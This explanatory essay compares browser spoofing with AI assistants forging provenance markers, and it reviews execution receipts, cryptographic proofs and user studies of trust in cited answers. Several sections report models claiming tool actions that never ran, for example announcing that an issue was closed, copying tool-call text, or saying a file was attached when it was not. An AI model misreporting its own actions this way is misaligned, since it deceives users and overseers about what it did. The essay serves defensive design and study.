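Security researchers call forging a marker "spoofing". *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (Ye, Smith and Anthony, 2005) credits a 1997 paper by Felten and colleagues with showing that a malicious website could forge many of the signs people use to identify a site. *The Line of Death* (Lawrence, 2017) explains that spoofing is hard to prevent because someone who fully controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including the application's own interface.

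### The part of the screen that belongs to the browser

Browsers respond by keeping a trusted display area, a part of the screen that only the browser can draw. It is usually the strip at the top that holds the address bar, and the website controls everything below. Browser developers call the boundary the "line of death" because trusting what is below it can be disastrous.

The boundary has gaps. The strip at the top also contains the page's title and icon, which the website chooses. When a page fills the whole screen, the strip disappears. According to Lawrence, nearly all phones have a similar problem, because an app can fill the small screen and imitate another app or the operating system. Browsers also sometimes need more room, for example to ask for camera permission, so they draw a box that hangs down over the page. In Chrome, these boxes used to have a small arrow that crossed the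 boundary, which no website could do. Some websites then drew a similar arrow inside the page, and Lawrence expected most users to be fooled.

Many users don't know the boundary exists. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, a guide for people who work on the browser, reports that users do not understand the concept well. They pay less attention to where something appears than to whether it looks familiar and has cues such as a logo or an account name.

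### Padlocks inside the page

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 people 7 real websites and 12 fake ones and asked which were real. Participants accepted about 75% of the real sites and 47% of the fakes, a discernment of about 28 points. They probably did better than they would have in ordinary browsing, because they knew to look for fakes. The table gives four of the sites.

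| Site | Real or fake | Notable features | People who judged it real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of the West | Fake | Padlock drawn in the page; "vv" instead of "w" in the address | 20 of 22 |
| PayPal | Fake | Imitation of the browser's address bar and security signs | 18 of 22 |
| PayPal | Real | Padlock drawn in the page, which was not encrypted | 20 of 22 |
| E*Trade | Real | Encrypted connection; plain page at another company's address | 5 of 22 |

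A padlock in the page was just a picture that any website could include, unlike the padlock in the browser's frame. The site with genuine encryption did worst of these four, although its odd address gave people a reason to suspect it.

The experiment can't show how much the pictures of padlocks contributed, because the sites also differed in many other ways. The six fakes with a padlock picture fooled people 49% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the other six. The participants' own accounts are more revealing. Five participants judged sites only by the content of the page and never looked at the browser's frame, and they had the five lowest scores. Some people who did notice the browser's padlock gave more weight to a padlock in the page than to the browser's.

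Legitimate companies probably encouraged this mistake. *Reinforcing bad behaviour* (Stebila, 2010) examined the login pages of 125 popular websites in September 2009. About 20% of the sites, and 70% of the banks among them, displayed a lock icon in the page. Five percent of all the sites did so on an unencrypted page. Only 5 of the 125 sites avoided every misleading practice that Stebila looked for, which also included confusing addresses and hidden address bars. Stebila studied websites, not users, so the claim that these practices taught people to look in the wrong place is an inference. An AI company could create the same habit by letting its model put green check marks and "verified" headings on ordinary answers.

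### A browser window inside a web page

A forger can also copy the whole trusted area. In a picture-in-picture attack, a web page displays a fake browser window, including an address bar with the right address. Jackson and colleagues included three of these among the 12 sites in their 2006 test, and participants judged them legitimate 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that the fake windows worked as well as the best other technique, a nearly identical address such as the one with "vv". Those addresses fooled people 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning.

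The fake windows passed some checks. Clicking the padlock showed false certificate details, and users could drag the windows, though not off the page. Only 3 of the 27 participants rejected all three fakes. Two of these participants had tried a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the other refused to trust any pop-up window.

One fake window matched the colors of the computer's real windows and two did not, but this made no difference to how many people accepted them. Most participants struggled to see the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Security professionals can miss it too. Lawrence recalls that a large financial company passed a screenshot of such an attack around its information security department and nobody could tell it was a fake, although the inner window was in the style of Windows XP and the outer one in the style of Windows Vista.

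### When the model copies the marker

Phishers forge security signs to steal from people, but an AI model can forge a provenance marker without any intent to deceive. A model tends to continue patterns in the text it receives, so if an application records earlier tool use as ordinary text, the model can write a similar record itself.

Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development company Quarterback, describes a case of this in TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long programming sessions the software replaced earlier steps with short summaries. The problem developed as follows:

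1. The model began to report actions it hadn't taken. It would write "Done — issue #377 is now closed" when no tool had run and the issue was still open. In short or fresh sessions, the same model called its tools correctly.
2. The developers suspected the summaries, which often described completed actions without any evidence of a tool call. They added a line of text to each summary that named the tools the model had called.
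3. After many such summaries, the model began writing these lines itself without calling any tools.
4. The software added the false reports to the compressed history, where they looked the same as the true ones and gave the model more examples to copy.

A hypothetical history shows why the model would continue.

| Entry in the compressed history | What happened |
|---|---|
| Closed issue 375. Tools used: close_issue | The tool ran. |
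| Closed issue 376. Tools used: close_issue | The tool ran. |
| Closed issue 377. Tools used: close_issue | The model wrote this text and no tool ran. |

When the user asks the model to close issue 378, the obvious continuation is another entry like these. The history contains no example of an actual tool call, because the software removed the structured calls when it wrote the summaries. Cavale's solution is to keep the runtime's structured records when compressing the history.

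This is one developer's report, with no counts and no model name, and Cavale's company sells a product in this field. The title also exaggerates the safety feature's role, since the model's output already included false claims of completed actions. The added lines made those claims more convincing, but without counts we can't tell whether the lines also made such claims more common.

Other developers have reported similar copying, for example in pi-mono, an open-source programming agent. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini's tool calls carry a signature that it relies on to process the tool's result. Calls that Claude made earlier in a session lacked this signature, so pi-mono rewrote them as text beginning "[Tool Call:" before passing the session to Gemini 3. According to a January 2026 bug fix quoted in a session log on Traces, Gemini 3 then copied that text instead of calling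 tools.

A shorter log on Traces records what the project's maintainer did next. In a brief test with one earlier call, Gemini 3 called its tool properly, and the maintainer guessed that the model eventually confuses the formats. The contributor had proposed deleting the old calls, but this would have left Gemini 3 without the tools' results. The maintainer kept the calls as text and added the words "Do not mimic this format".

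By March 2026, users of another agent, OpenClaw, were receiving replies that contained those words while their tools failed to run, according to CoClaw's *Model outputs '[Historical context]' / tool-call JSON instead of a normal reply*. CoClaw, an unofficial help site, blames models and services that don't handle tool calls reliably. The model may have been copying its history, including the instruction not to copy.

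Other reports describe tool-calling errors in long sessions too. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes a model that was asked for a summary after more than 100 tool-related messages but kept to the tool-calling pattern. It wrote the summary once the developers put the whole history into a single message. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reports that the data for a tool call sometimes appeared in the model's answer instead of triggering a call, typically in longer conversations.

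A model can also pick up the format from its instructions. In *Agent does not actually invoke tools*, redvelvets, a user of the agent framework CrewAI, reported that a model wrote a complete record of several web searches, including lines labeled "Observation" where the runtime should have inserted the results. The search tool never ran, and the user's monitoring software recorded no activity. LangChain, another framework, has a setting that makes "Observation:" a stop sequence, a safeguard that Gurram's runtime lacked.

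Together, these reports make it credible that models reproduce text markers without running tools. None confirms Cavale's claim that false entries lead to more false entries, and none gives a rate.

Many of the copies are harmless because they look broken. A user who sees raw tool-call data instead of an answer knows that something has gone wrong. A convincing copy does much more harm, because it appears on answers that a missing marker would have exposed. In the earlier hypothetical example, the assistant skipped the tool for 60 of 1,000 questions, and users who relied only on the marker had a discernment of about 54 points. Now suppose the model adds a convincing copy to 30 of those 60 answers, and 25 of the 30 are wrong. Only 3% of all markers are then fake, but these users accept 72% of wrong answers instead of 44%, and their discernment falls to about 27 points.

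### Who else writes on the screen

The model is only one source of what a user sees in an AI chat.

| Source | What it can put on the screen |
|---|---|
| The model | Text, headings, tables, check marks and code blocks |
| Web pages and documents the assistant reads | Wording that the model quotes or repeats |
| Tools from other companies | Results, and possibly the tool's name and icon |
| Apps embedded in the chat | A whole panel with its own layout and buttons |

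Outlook.com used to show the notice "This message is from a trusted sender" in the same area as the message. According to Lawrence, phishers responded by putting fake copies of the notice at the top of their emails. An AI application that shows its marker as a line of text within the answer has the same weakness.

A genuine marker can also contain someone else's words. If a company names its tool "Verified Calculator", the application might accurately report "Used Verified Calculator", and users might think the result had been checked. Stebila found a similar problem in browsers, where two sites used a picture of a key as the icon shown in the browser's own frame. Chromium advises developers to keep such content out of the browser's interface as far as possible. For this reason, Chrome does not let websites add their own explanations to its permission requests.

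Formatting can look like evidence even when nobody has copied a marker. People associate code blocks and terminal transcripts with programs, and many applications display real program output in the same typeface and shaded box. In *Agent loops on malformed tool-call JSON*, a bug report for a small software project, a model repeatedly wrote tool calls in the wrong format. The runtime didn't recognize them and ran nothing, but the chat displayed each one as a code block. As the blocks accumulated, a user could easily have thought the model was getting work done.

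### Making a marker harder to copy

The most direct defence is to reserve a place for markers that the model's text can't reach, such as a strip above the answer. But users may not know that the position matters. In the study by Dhamija and colleagues, some people trusted a padlock in the page more than one in the browser's frame. A strip far from the answer would also attract little attention, as the browser's frame did in Sobey's study. A phone may have little room for a strip, and an embedded app that fills the screen could cover it. Chromium's developers warn that covering part of the real interface can be more dangerous than imitating it.

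An application can also give the marker features that the model cannot produce. AI companies have an advantage over browser makers here, because a browser has to let websites draw almost anything, while a chat application decides how to display the model's text. It can reserve a color and shape for markers, block anything similar in an answer, and remove text that matches a marker's wording. This should stop most accidental copies from reaching the user. It would not stop the model from writing "I ran the script", and embedded apps would still control their own panels.

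A marker could also open the runtime's record when the user clicks it, perhaps with a signature that the model can't forge. But this only helps people who click. Chrome users rarely opened the site-information box, and in the picture-in-picture test only two people caught every fake by trying a feature the fakes lacked. Chromium points out that a fake permission request does limited harm because clicking "Allow" grants nothing. But a fake provenance marker does harm as soon as the user believes it, because a marker's only purpose is to inform.

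Users could instead choose a personal image or color for their markers. A website can't copy an image it can't access, and a model normally has no access to the colors on the user's screen. Jackson and colleagues describe earlier designs that made each user's browser look different. They consider the one by Ye, Smith and Anthony a complete solution to fake windows, but note that it requires interface changes that might seem unnecessary to users. Lawrence's favorite idea was the "petname", a personal label for each website that a forger would have to guess.

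The evidence on personalization is discouraging. Most bank customers logged in even when the picture they had chosen was missing. Participants in the picture-in-picture study accepted fake windows in the wrong color as often as those in the right one. They had not chosen the colors, and nobody had told them to look for a mismatch, so training might improve the result. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a custom icon in the address bar could work better than a custom color scheme.

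All of these defences prevent a forger from producing a perfect marker, but the user still has to notice that the real marker is missing. A forged copy makes this harder because something resembling a marker is already on the screen. A user who sees "ran code" in the answer has little reason to check whether the reserved strip above it is empty.

Dhamija and colleagues therefore recommend telling users when something is untrusted instead of relying on them to notice that a sign of trust is missing. The Chromium project similarly prefers warnings to reassuring badges, partly because attackers have less reason to fake a warning. Scammers sometimes fake warnings, for example to sell useless antivirus software, but there is no benefit to a model in disclosing that it skipped a tool call.

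The reserved strip could display the "No code was run for this answer" notice suggested earlier, which the model could not remove. A forged "ran code" line would then appear just below a notice that contradicts it. The user would still have to decide which to believe, and some of the people who trusted a padlock in the page over the browser's own would probably believe the forged line.

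## Recording the execution and checking the answer against it

A notice such as "No code was run for this answer" can be trusted only if the application has a reliable record of what ran. The runtime can keep that record where the model can't write to it. The application can then compare the answer with what the tool returned, which exposes some misreported results that a "ran code" line doesn't reveal.

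### What an execution receipt contains

An execution receipt is a record of a tool call that the runtime makes, and often signs so that the model cannot forge it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives the example of an assistant that searches a user's email for messages from Alice. The runtime performs the search and fills in these fields:

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
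|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Lets the answer refer to this call |
| Tool name | email_search | Shows which tool ran |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the search terms | Reveals later changes to the stored input |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the raw results | Reveals later changes to the stored output |
| Result count | 3 | Can be compared with the answer |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Can be compared with the answer |
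| Time and duration | February 18, 2024, 23:46:40 UTC; 150 milliseconds | Ties the receipt to a particular moment |
| Signature | A code that depends on a secret key | Shows that someone with the key made the receipt |

A hash is a short value computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If somebody edits the stored search results, they no longer match the hash in the receipt. The hash doesn't contain the results, so the runtime also has to keep the original input and output for people to read.

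A tool call's input can matter as much as its output. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent asked to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. A "sent email" marker would have been accurate, and only the input would have revealed that the attachment was missing.

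The runtime makes the signature by running several of the fields and a secret key through HMAC-SHA256, a standard function that returns a 256-bit code. To check a receipt later, it repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. The model may be able to describe this procedure exactly, and it can easily write a code that looks right, but without the key it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 10^77.

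Basu's published signature formula covers the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the facts. Someone who could edit the receipt could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still match, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. A developer could fix this by adding the missing fields to the formula, or by recounting the messages in the stored output, which the signed hash protects.

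A model that can only write text couldn't alter the runtime's records, even unsigned ones. Signatures matter more for agents that can run commands on the computer where the records are stored. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore keeps the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its tools, and removes it from the settings that the tools receive. But other software running under the same user account might be able to read a key stored in a file, and an agent with another way to act, such as direct access to the command line, can do things that leave no receipt.

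### Three emails or five

Suppose the search returns three messages and the assistant replies, "Alice sent you 5 emails." An application with a bare marker displays "Searched email" beside this answer, just as it would if the number were right. Basu's system, NabaOS, checks the answer as follows:

1. The runtime gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
2. The model writes its answer, then labels each claim with its source and the identifier of the supporting receipt.
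3. The checking software looks up the receipt and verifies its signature.
4. It compares the 5 in the answer with the 3 in the receipt and finds a mismatch.
5. The application shows the answer with a label that reflects the result.

The table shows what a user might see for several versions of the answer. The wording of the displays is hypothetical.

| Answer | Bare marker | Check against the receipt |
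|---|---|---|
| "Alice sent you 3 emails." | Searched email | Matches the search: 3 emails |
| "Alice sent you 5 emails." | Searched email | Does not match the search: 3 emails |
| "You have no emails from Alice." | Searched email | Does not match the search: 3 emails |
| "Alice seems worried about the deadline." | Searched email | The assistant's interpretation of 3 emails |
| "Alice sent you 3 emails," but no search ran | None | No search found |

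The bare marker is the same in the first four rows, although two of the answers in those rows are false. The check also shows the user something in the last row, where a bare marker would leave a blank.

A receipt could expose some of the other failures that occur even when the marker is accurate. When a tool reports success but returns nothing, the receipt contains no value to match the model's invented bank balance. If the tool looked up Manchester instead of London, software could find the error by comparing the city in the answer with the city in the tool's input.

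*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the same idea to individual figures. The model attaches a reference to each number, such as the database entry giving the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.7%. The software that displays the answer looks up the entry and adds a "verified" badge only if the number matches. The application's developer decides what counts as a match. An exact rule would reject "6%", while a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers would accept it.

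The model can't forge this badge by writing a check mark, because the display software ignores such symbols when deciding what to verify. But the badge guarantees only the number. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the reference for the Philippines, the number would still match its entry.

Numbers without a reference get no badge. Solatorio expects users to treat these numbers with caution, but many may overlook a missing badge, as browser users did. The interface can show a warning on a number that fails the check.

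### How well the check finds errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each contained a user's request, a simulated tool output and an answer. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted an error into an otherwise correct answer, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The other 600 had no errors.

NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a small classifier that looked for suspicious features in the answer, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences detected 45%.

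| Inserted error | Detected by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that the tool found nothing | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a sender or price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as the tool's output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures aren't quite consistent. Each type of error had 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The rates for the four languages do average about 91%. It is also odd that NabaOS missed about 6% of the invented tool calls, since Basu describes finding them as simply looking up a receipt that doesn't exist.

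NabaOS also sorts answers into five trust levels. The table gives the share of claims at each level that were correct.

| Trust level | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Fully Verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly Verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Ungrounded (no tool evidence) | 71.2% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |

Basu calls these levels well calibrated, but the experiment had no users, so the term describes the labels and not people's trust. A user might trust "Partial" claims as much as "Fully Verified" ones, or assume that "Ungrounded" and "Unreliable" mean the same thing, although "Ungrounded" claims were three times as likely to be correct.

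The 98.7% also depends on the kinds of errors Basu inserted. All six types involve a mismatch between the answer and the evidence, which is what NabaOS checks for. The shop owner's wrong average order value produces no such mismatch, because the program did return 50. NabaOS would probably label it "Fully Verified". If mistakes like that are common in real use, the top label will be correct less often than it was in the test.

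Part of the method relies on the model labeling its own claims. Claude supplied the labels about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. When a model leaves them out, NabaOS treats the whole answer as ungrounded. A model could also label a guess as a tool's output, and the software might not detect the error. According to Basu, the checks for invented tool calls and wrong counts work without these labels.

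Maxwell's test used less artificial material. Two AI models wrote 60 replies after real tool calls, some of which Maxwell had rigged to fail or act on the wrong target. In 26 replies, the model made claims about its actions that the receipts didn't support. Maxwell's software caught 25 of these, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 honest replies, a false alarm rate of 38% compared with Basu's 4%. Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names the software didn't recognize. The other seven were honest reports of failure, such as "I tried to save the file, but it failed", which the software misread as claims of success.

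The receipts still helped. Without them, the same software flagged 24 of the 34 honest replies and caught no more of the false ones. Interpreting the prose was the hard part, because the software has to work out which action a sentence claims before it can look for a matching receipt. A general-purpose AI model that read the same records did about as well, with 12 false alarms, but took nearly eight times as long. The rates are imprecise with so few replies, and Maxwell's software checks claims about actions while Basu's mostly checks counts and facts. Even so, the gap suggests that software with a 4% false alarm rate on made-up scenarios may raise false alarms more often in practice, which matters for any application that bases warnings on these checks.

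### Whom the user has to trust

Developers can choose between a log kept by the operator, a receipt from the service that received the request, and a cryptographic proof of the computation. A receipt is no more trustworthy than whoever holds the signing key.

The operator, the company that runs the assistant, can easily keep a log. Basu's receipts are this kind of record because the operator's runtime signs them. They protect against a model that invents results but, as Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents*, not against a dishonest operator, who could delete a receipt or sign a false one. With HMAC, anyone who has the key to check a receipt can also forge one. Maxwell instead uses signatures that outsiders can check with a public key, but the operator could still sign false records.

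Google signs Gemini's reasoning as well as its tool calls, and Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). These signatures let each company recognize its own model's content when a developer sends it back, but outsiders can't use them to verify where the content came from.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign the receipt instead. In the email example, this would be the email provider. The system, called Sello, works as follows:

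1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log.
5. The owner retrieves the receipt, checks the signature and decrypts it.

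In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to the log. The main obstacle is adoption. Services have little reason to issue these receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

The owner must also trust the service and the directory that lists each service's key. A service could conspire with the operator, and a log could return some valid receipts but omit others. Figuera adds that an agent that contacts no services leaves no receipts, so the owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted somewhere else. This ambiguity is less of a problem for exposing fabricated execution. If an assistant claims to have searched a mailbox but the email provider has no receipt, that is strong evidence against the claim, as long as the provider issues a receipt for every search and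 the log returns them all.

Sello would add little to a "ran code" marker in ChatGPT or Claude, because the company that runs the assistant usually runs the sandbox too, so it would be signing the receipt itself.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) suggests other ways to avoid relying on the operator, including special hardware and notarized records of web connections. With a notarized record, a third party helps confirm what a website sent, so the website doesn't have to issue receipts.

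A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the operator's account of the computation. The operator first publishes a commitment to a particular model, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. After running the model, the operator generates a proof that this model produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to an agent's interactions with its tools.

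These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which the proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a fairly small model, Llama 2 7B, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The same paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds but rests on weaker assumptions. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems need about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At those rates, proving a 300-token answer would take between 6 seconds and 4.5 minutes.

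In one test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving only a random sample of the steps took 22% as long as proving all of them, but had at most an 11% chance of catching a single false step.

Basu emphasizes that even a complete proof can show only that the model ran correctly, and a model that runs correctly can still output a made-up sales total.

| Guarantee | Whom the user must trust | Cost | What it leaves open |
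|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log or receipts | The company running the assistant | About 12 milliseconds per answer in Basu's test | The operator can alter or omit records |
| Receipt signed by the service | The service and the directory of keys | Under a millisecond per call, plus adoption by every service | Missing receipts, conspiracy, and tools the operator runs itself |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody's account of the run, but the proof system must be sound | Seconds to minutes per answer | Whether the answer is true |

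For most users, the operator's log is probably enough. They have more reason to worry about a model inventing a number than about OpenAI or Google forging a record of a spreadsheet calculation. The other two guarantees make more sense when the operator has something to gain from a false record, for example in a dispute over a payment. None of the three compares the answer with the tool's output, so each would still need a check like Basu's.

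### From the source to the sentence

A receipt covers one tool call, but an answer depends on a longer chain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording how AI agents reach their answers, and distinguishes links that software can log from links that somebody has to infer or judge. The table applies the survey's distinctions to the shop owner's question about the average order value.

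| Link | In the example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Source to argument | The model writes code based on the spreadsheet's columns. | Compare the contents or trace the flow of data |
| Argument to tool | The sandbox receives the code. | Read the runtime's log |
| Tool to output | The program returns 50. | Read the runtime's log |
| Output to model | The model receives the 50 before it writes the answer. | Read the runtime's log |
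| Influence on the answer | The model would have written something else without the 50. | Run the task again with a different output |
| Support for the sentence | The 50 justifies "Your average order value is $50." | Judge whether the evidence supports the claim |

The log is most reliable in the middle of the chain. It can show that the model received the 50, but not that the number affected the answer. More detailed logging wouldn't show that either, so Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who need to know make it possible to rerun the task.

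Even if a rerun showed that the 50 determined the answer, the 50 is the average per row and doesn't support a sentence about the average order. A person or another AI model has to read the evidence and the sentence together to judge whether the evidence supports the sentence.

The model can add a citation or label indicating that the evidence supports its sentence, as in NabaOS. Wang and colleagues consider such self-reports the weakest kind of link, because a model can cite a source that doesn't support the claim. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because it preserves mistaken links along with correct ones.

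In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested receipts that tie the exact wording of a claim to a passage in a source and to the steps the agent took. They tampered with receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or reordering the steps, and their software rejected all 144 altered receipts. They then attached misleading claims to 16 otherwise valid receipts. A simple check for support, which required at least half of the claim's words to appear in the source, accepted all 16. Such a check would also accept "profits rose by 12%" as a summary of "profits fell by 12%".

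In a small test, the word-matching check accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims, while a stricter check that looked for conflicting numbers, names and statements accepted none. In a larger test, the stricter check accepted about 7% of unsupported claims, and about 9% of those with unfamiliar kinds of error.

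## Experiments with evidence displays in AI answers

A check that catches errors helps only if users respond to what it displays. A direct test would give people the same AI answers with and without a "ran code" line, include some fabricated executions, and record which answers they accept. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest available evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which people read records of an AI agent's work or saw answers accompanied by sources, explanations or counts of verified claims. Like provenance markers, these displays give users some information about where an answer came from.

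Some people already treat sources as a sign that a tool ran. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The researchers also showed the interviewees a mock-up of a design very like a provenance marker, a bubble reading "Researched" that opened to show how many sources the chatbot had consulted. Because the bubble was only a mock-up, the interviews can't show whether one in a working chatbot would change what people believe.

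Other users don't know whether a tool could have run. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who asked the model whether it could run code. It suggests icons for features such as code execution, but warns that showing when a feature is present may not be enough, because users tend to overestimate what assistants can do.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

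A full record of an agent's steps contains far more information than a marker, but people still miss errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of displays that listed and summarized what an agent had done. Long lists overwhelmed people, while summaries could hide the step where something went wrong. The researchers then designed a new display, which increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. In the controlled study, many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which is a good way to check an agent's work but removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

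*From Watching to Steering* (2026) had a better result. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions, such as where an error had occurred, about ten records from real coding sessions. They did better with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary terminal log. But they knew from the questions what to look for, and a user who has just received a finished answer gets no such prompt. Developers seem to look less carefully in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review.

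The case closest to fabricated execution comes from a security operations center, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that looked up suspicious files and addresses and at first presented the results as text. Analysts couldn't tell real results from invented ones without running the tool themselves, and one insisted on repeating every query. The developers therefore made the software that runs the tools take a screenshot of each page and attach it to the assistant's draft.

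The screenshot works like a panel that the application fills from the runtime's record, since the model doesn't produce it. It also suited the analysts, who already attached screenshots to their reports. But the deployment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the analysts caught more errors.

### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust any answer that looks sourced. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five numbered citations per answer. Some got links that a web search had found for that answer, and others got random links from other people's questions. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to see where it led.

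Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase is statistically significant but small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which overstates the certainty of the result.

Ding and colleagues write that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their main analysis, including a citation added 0.39 points to trust, and making it random subtracted 0.27, leaving a net gain of about 0.13. They didn't test whether that gain differs from zero, and the ratings varied enough that it could easily be chance. Their one direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly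 below answers with no citations.

The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Participants could discover that a link was irrelevant only by hovering over it, and they did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. So few checks could hardly lower the average that much unless the checked answers had very low ratings, which they did not. Part of the penalty may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

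Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. There are several possible reasons:

- Doubt about an answer led people to check it.
- Checking revealed a poor source and lowered their trust.
- Some people are both more skeptical and more inclined to check.

Ding and colleagues favor the first explanation, based on a philosophical account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. They also found that trust did not change significantly over the three questions after a check, even when the link was random. This suggests that checking did no lasting damage to trust, but it doesn't show how a check affected the rating of the checked answer. To find out, researchers would have to decide at random who checks. An AI company would face the same problem if it found that users who open a code panel trust the answer less, because users who already have doubts may be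 more likely to open it.

Nobody scored the chatbot's answers for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Warren and colleagues did control accuracy in their experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, to a gardening, medical or mathematical question. Most answers came with source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, or both. The researchers assigned these at random, so a wrong answer could come with a statement of high confidence.

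Sources and confidence labels had a small effect on how people perceived the answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. That isn't very reassuring, because in everyday use nobody reveals the right answer and people act on their first impression. The interviews suggest that a label could do harm by discouraging people from checking the answer themselves. One person took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

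### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured which answers people accepted. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own answer. The responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

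| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment was negative without sources because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources made them accept fewer wrong answers and, apparently, more correct ones. The increase for correct answers was not significant alone, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). Adding sources to a bare answer raised discernment by about 16 points, the most encouraging result for evidence displays in any of these experiments.

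A "ran code" line wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Theta's correct and wrong answers were equally likely to have sources, so the presence of sources didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The useful information was in the linked pages, which were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. A "ran code" line may itself indicate whether an answer is right, but it gives the user nothing to read unless the application also shows the code or its output.

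According to the tracking data, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a linked source, and participants opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. The table shows how often participants reached the right answer when Theta was wrong.

| When Theta was wrong | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No sources | 19.5% |
| Sources, none opened | 24.2% |
| Sources, at least one opened | 37.0% |

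People who opened a source did better, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Still, 63% of them gave Theta's wrong answer. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they clicked sources far more often, in 64% of cases. They probably checked more because they were being observed and because the researchers suggested in the second half that they could ask for sources. A company that tests its markers by watching people use them could likewise overestimate how often users check sources.

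In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". They differ from the Chrome users who carried on without the EV badge, perhaps because the participants had to judge every answer and saw sources on half of them. Missing sources were a misleading signal in this experiment, since Theta was right just as often without them.

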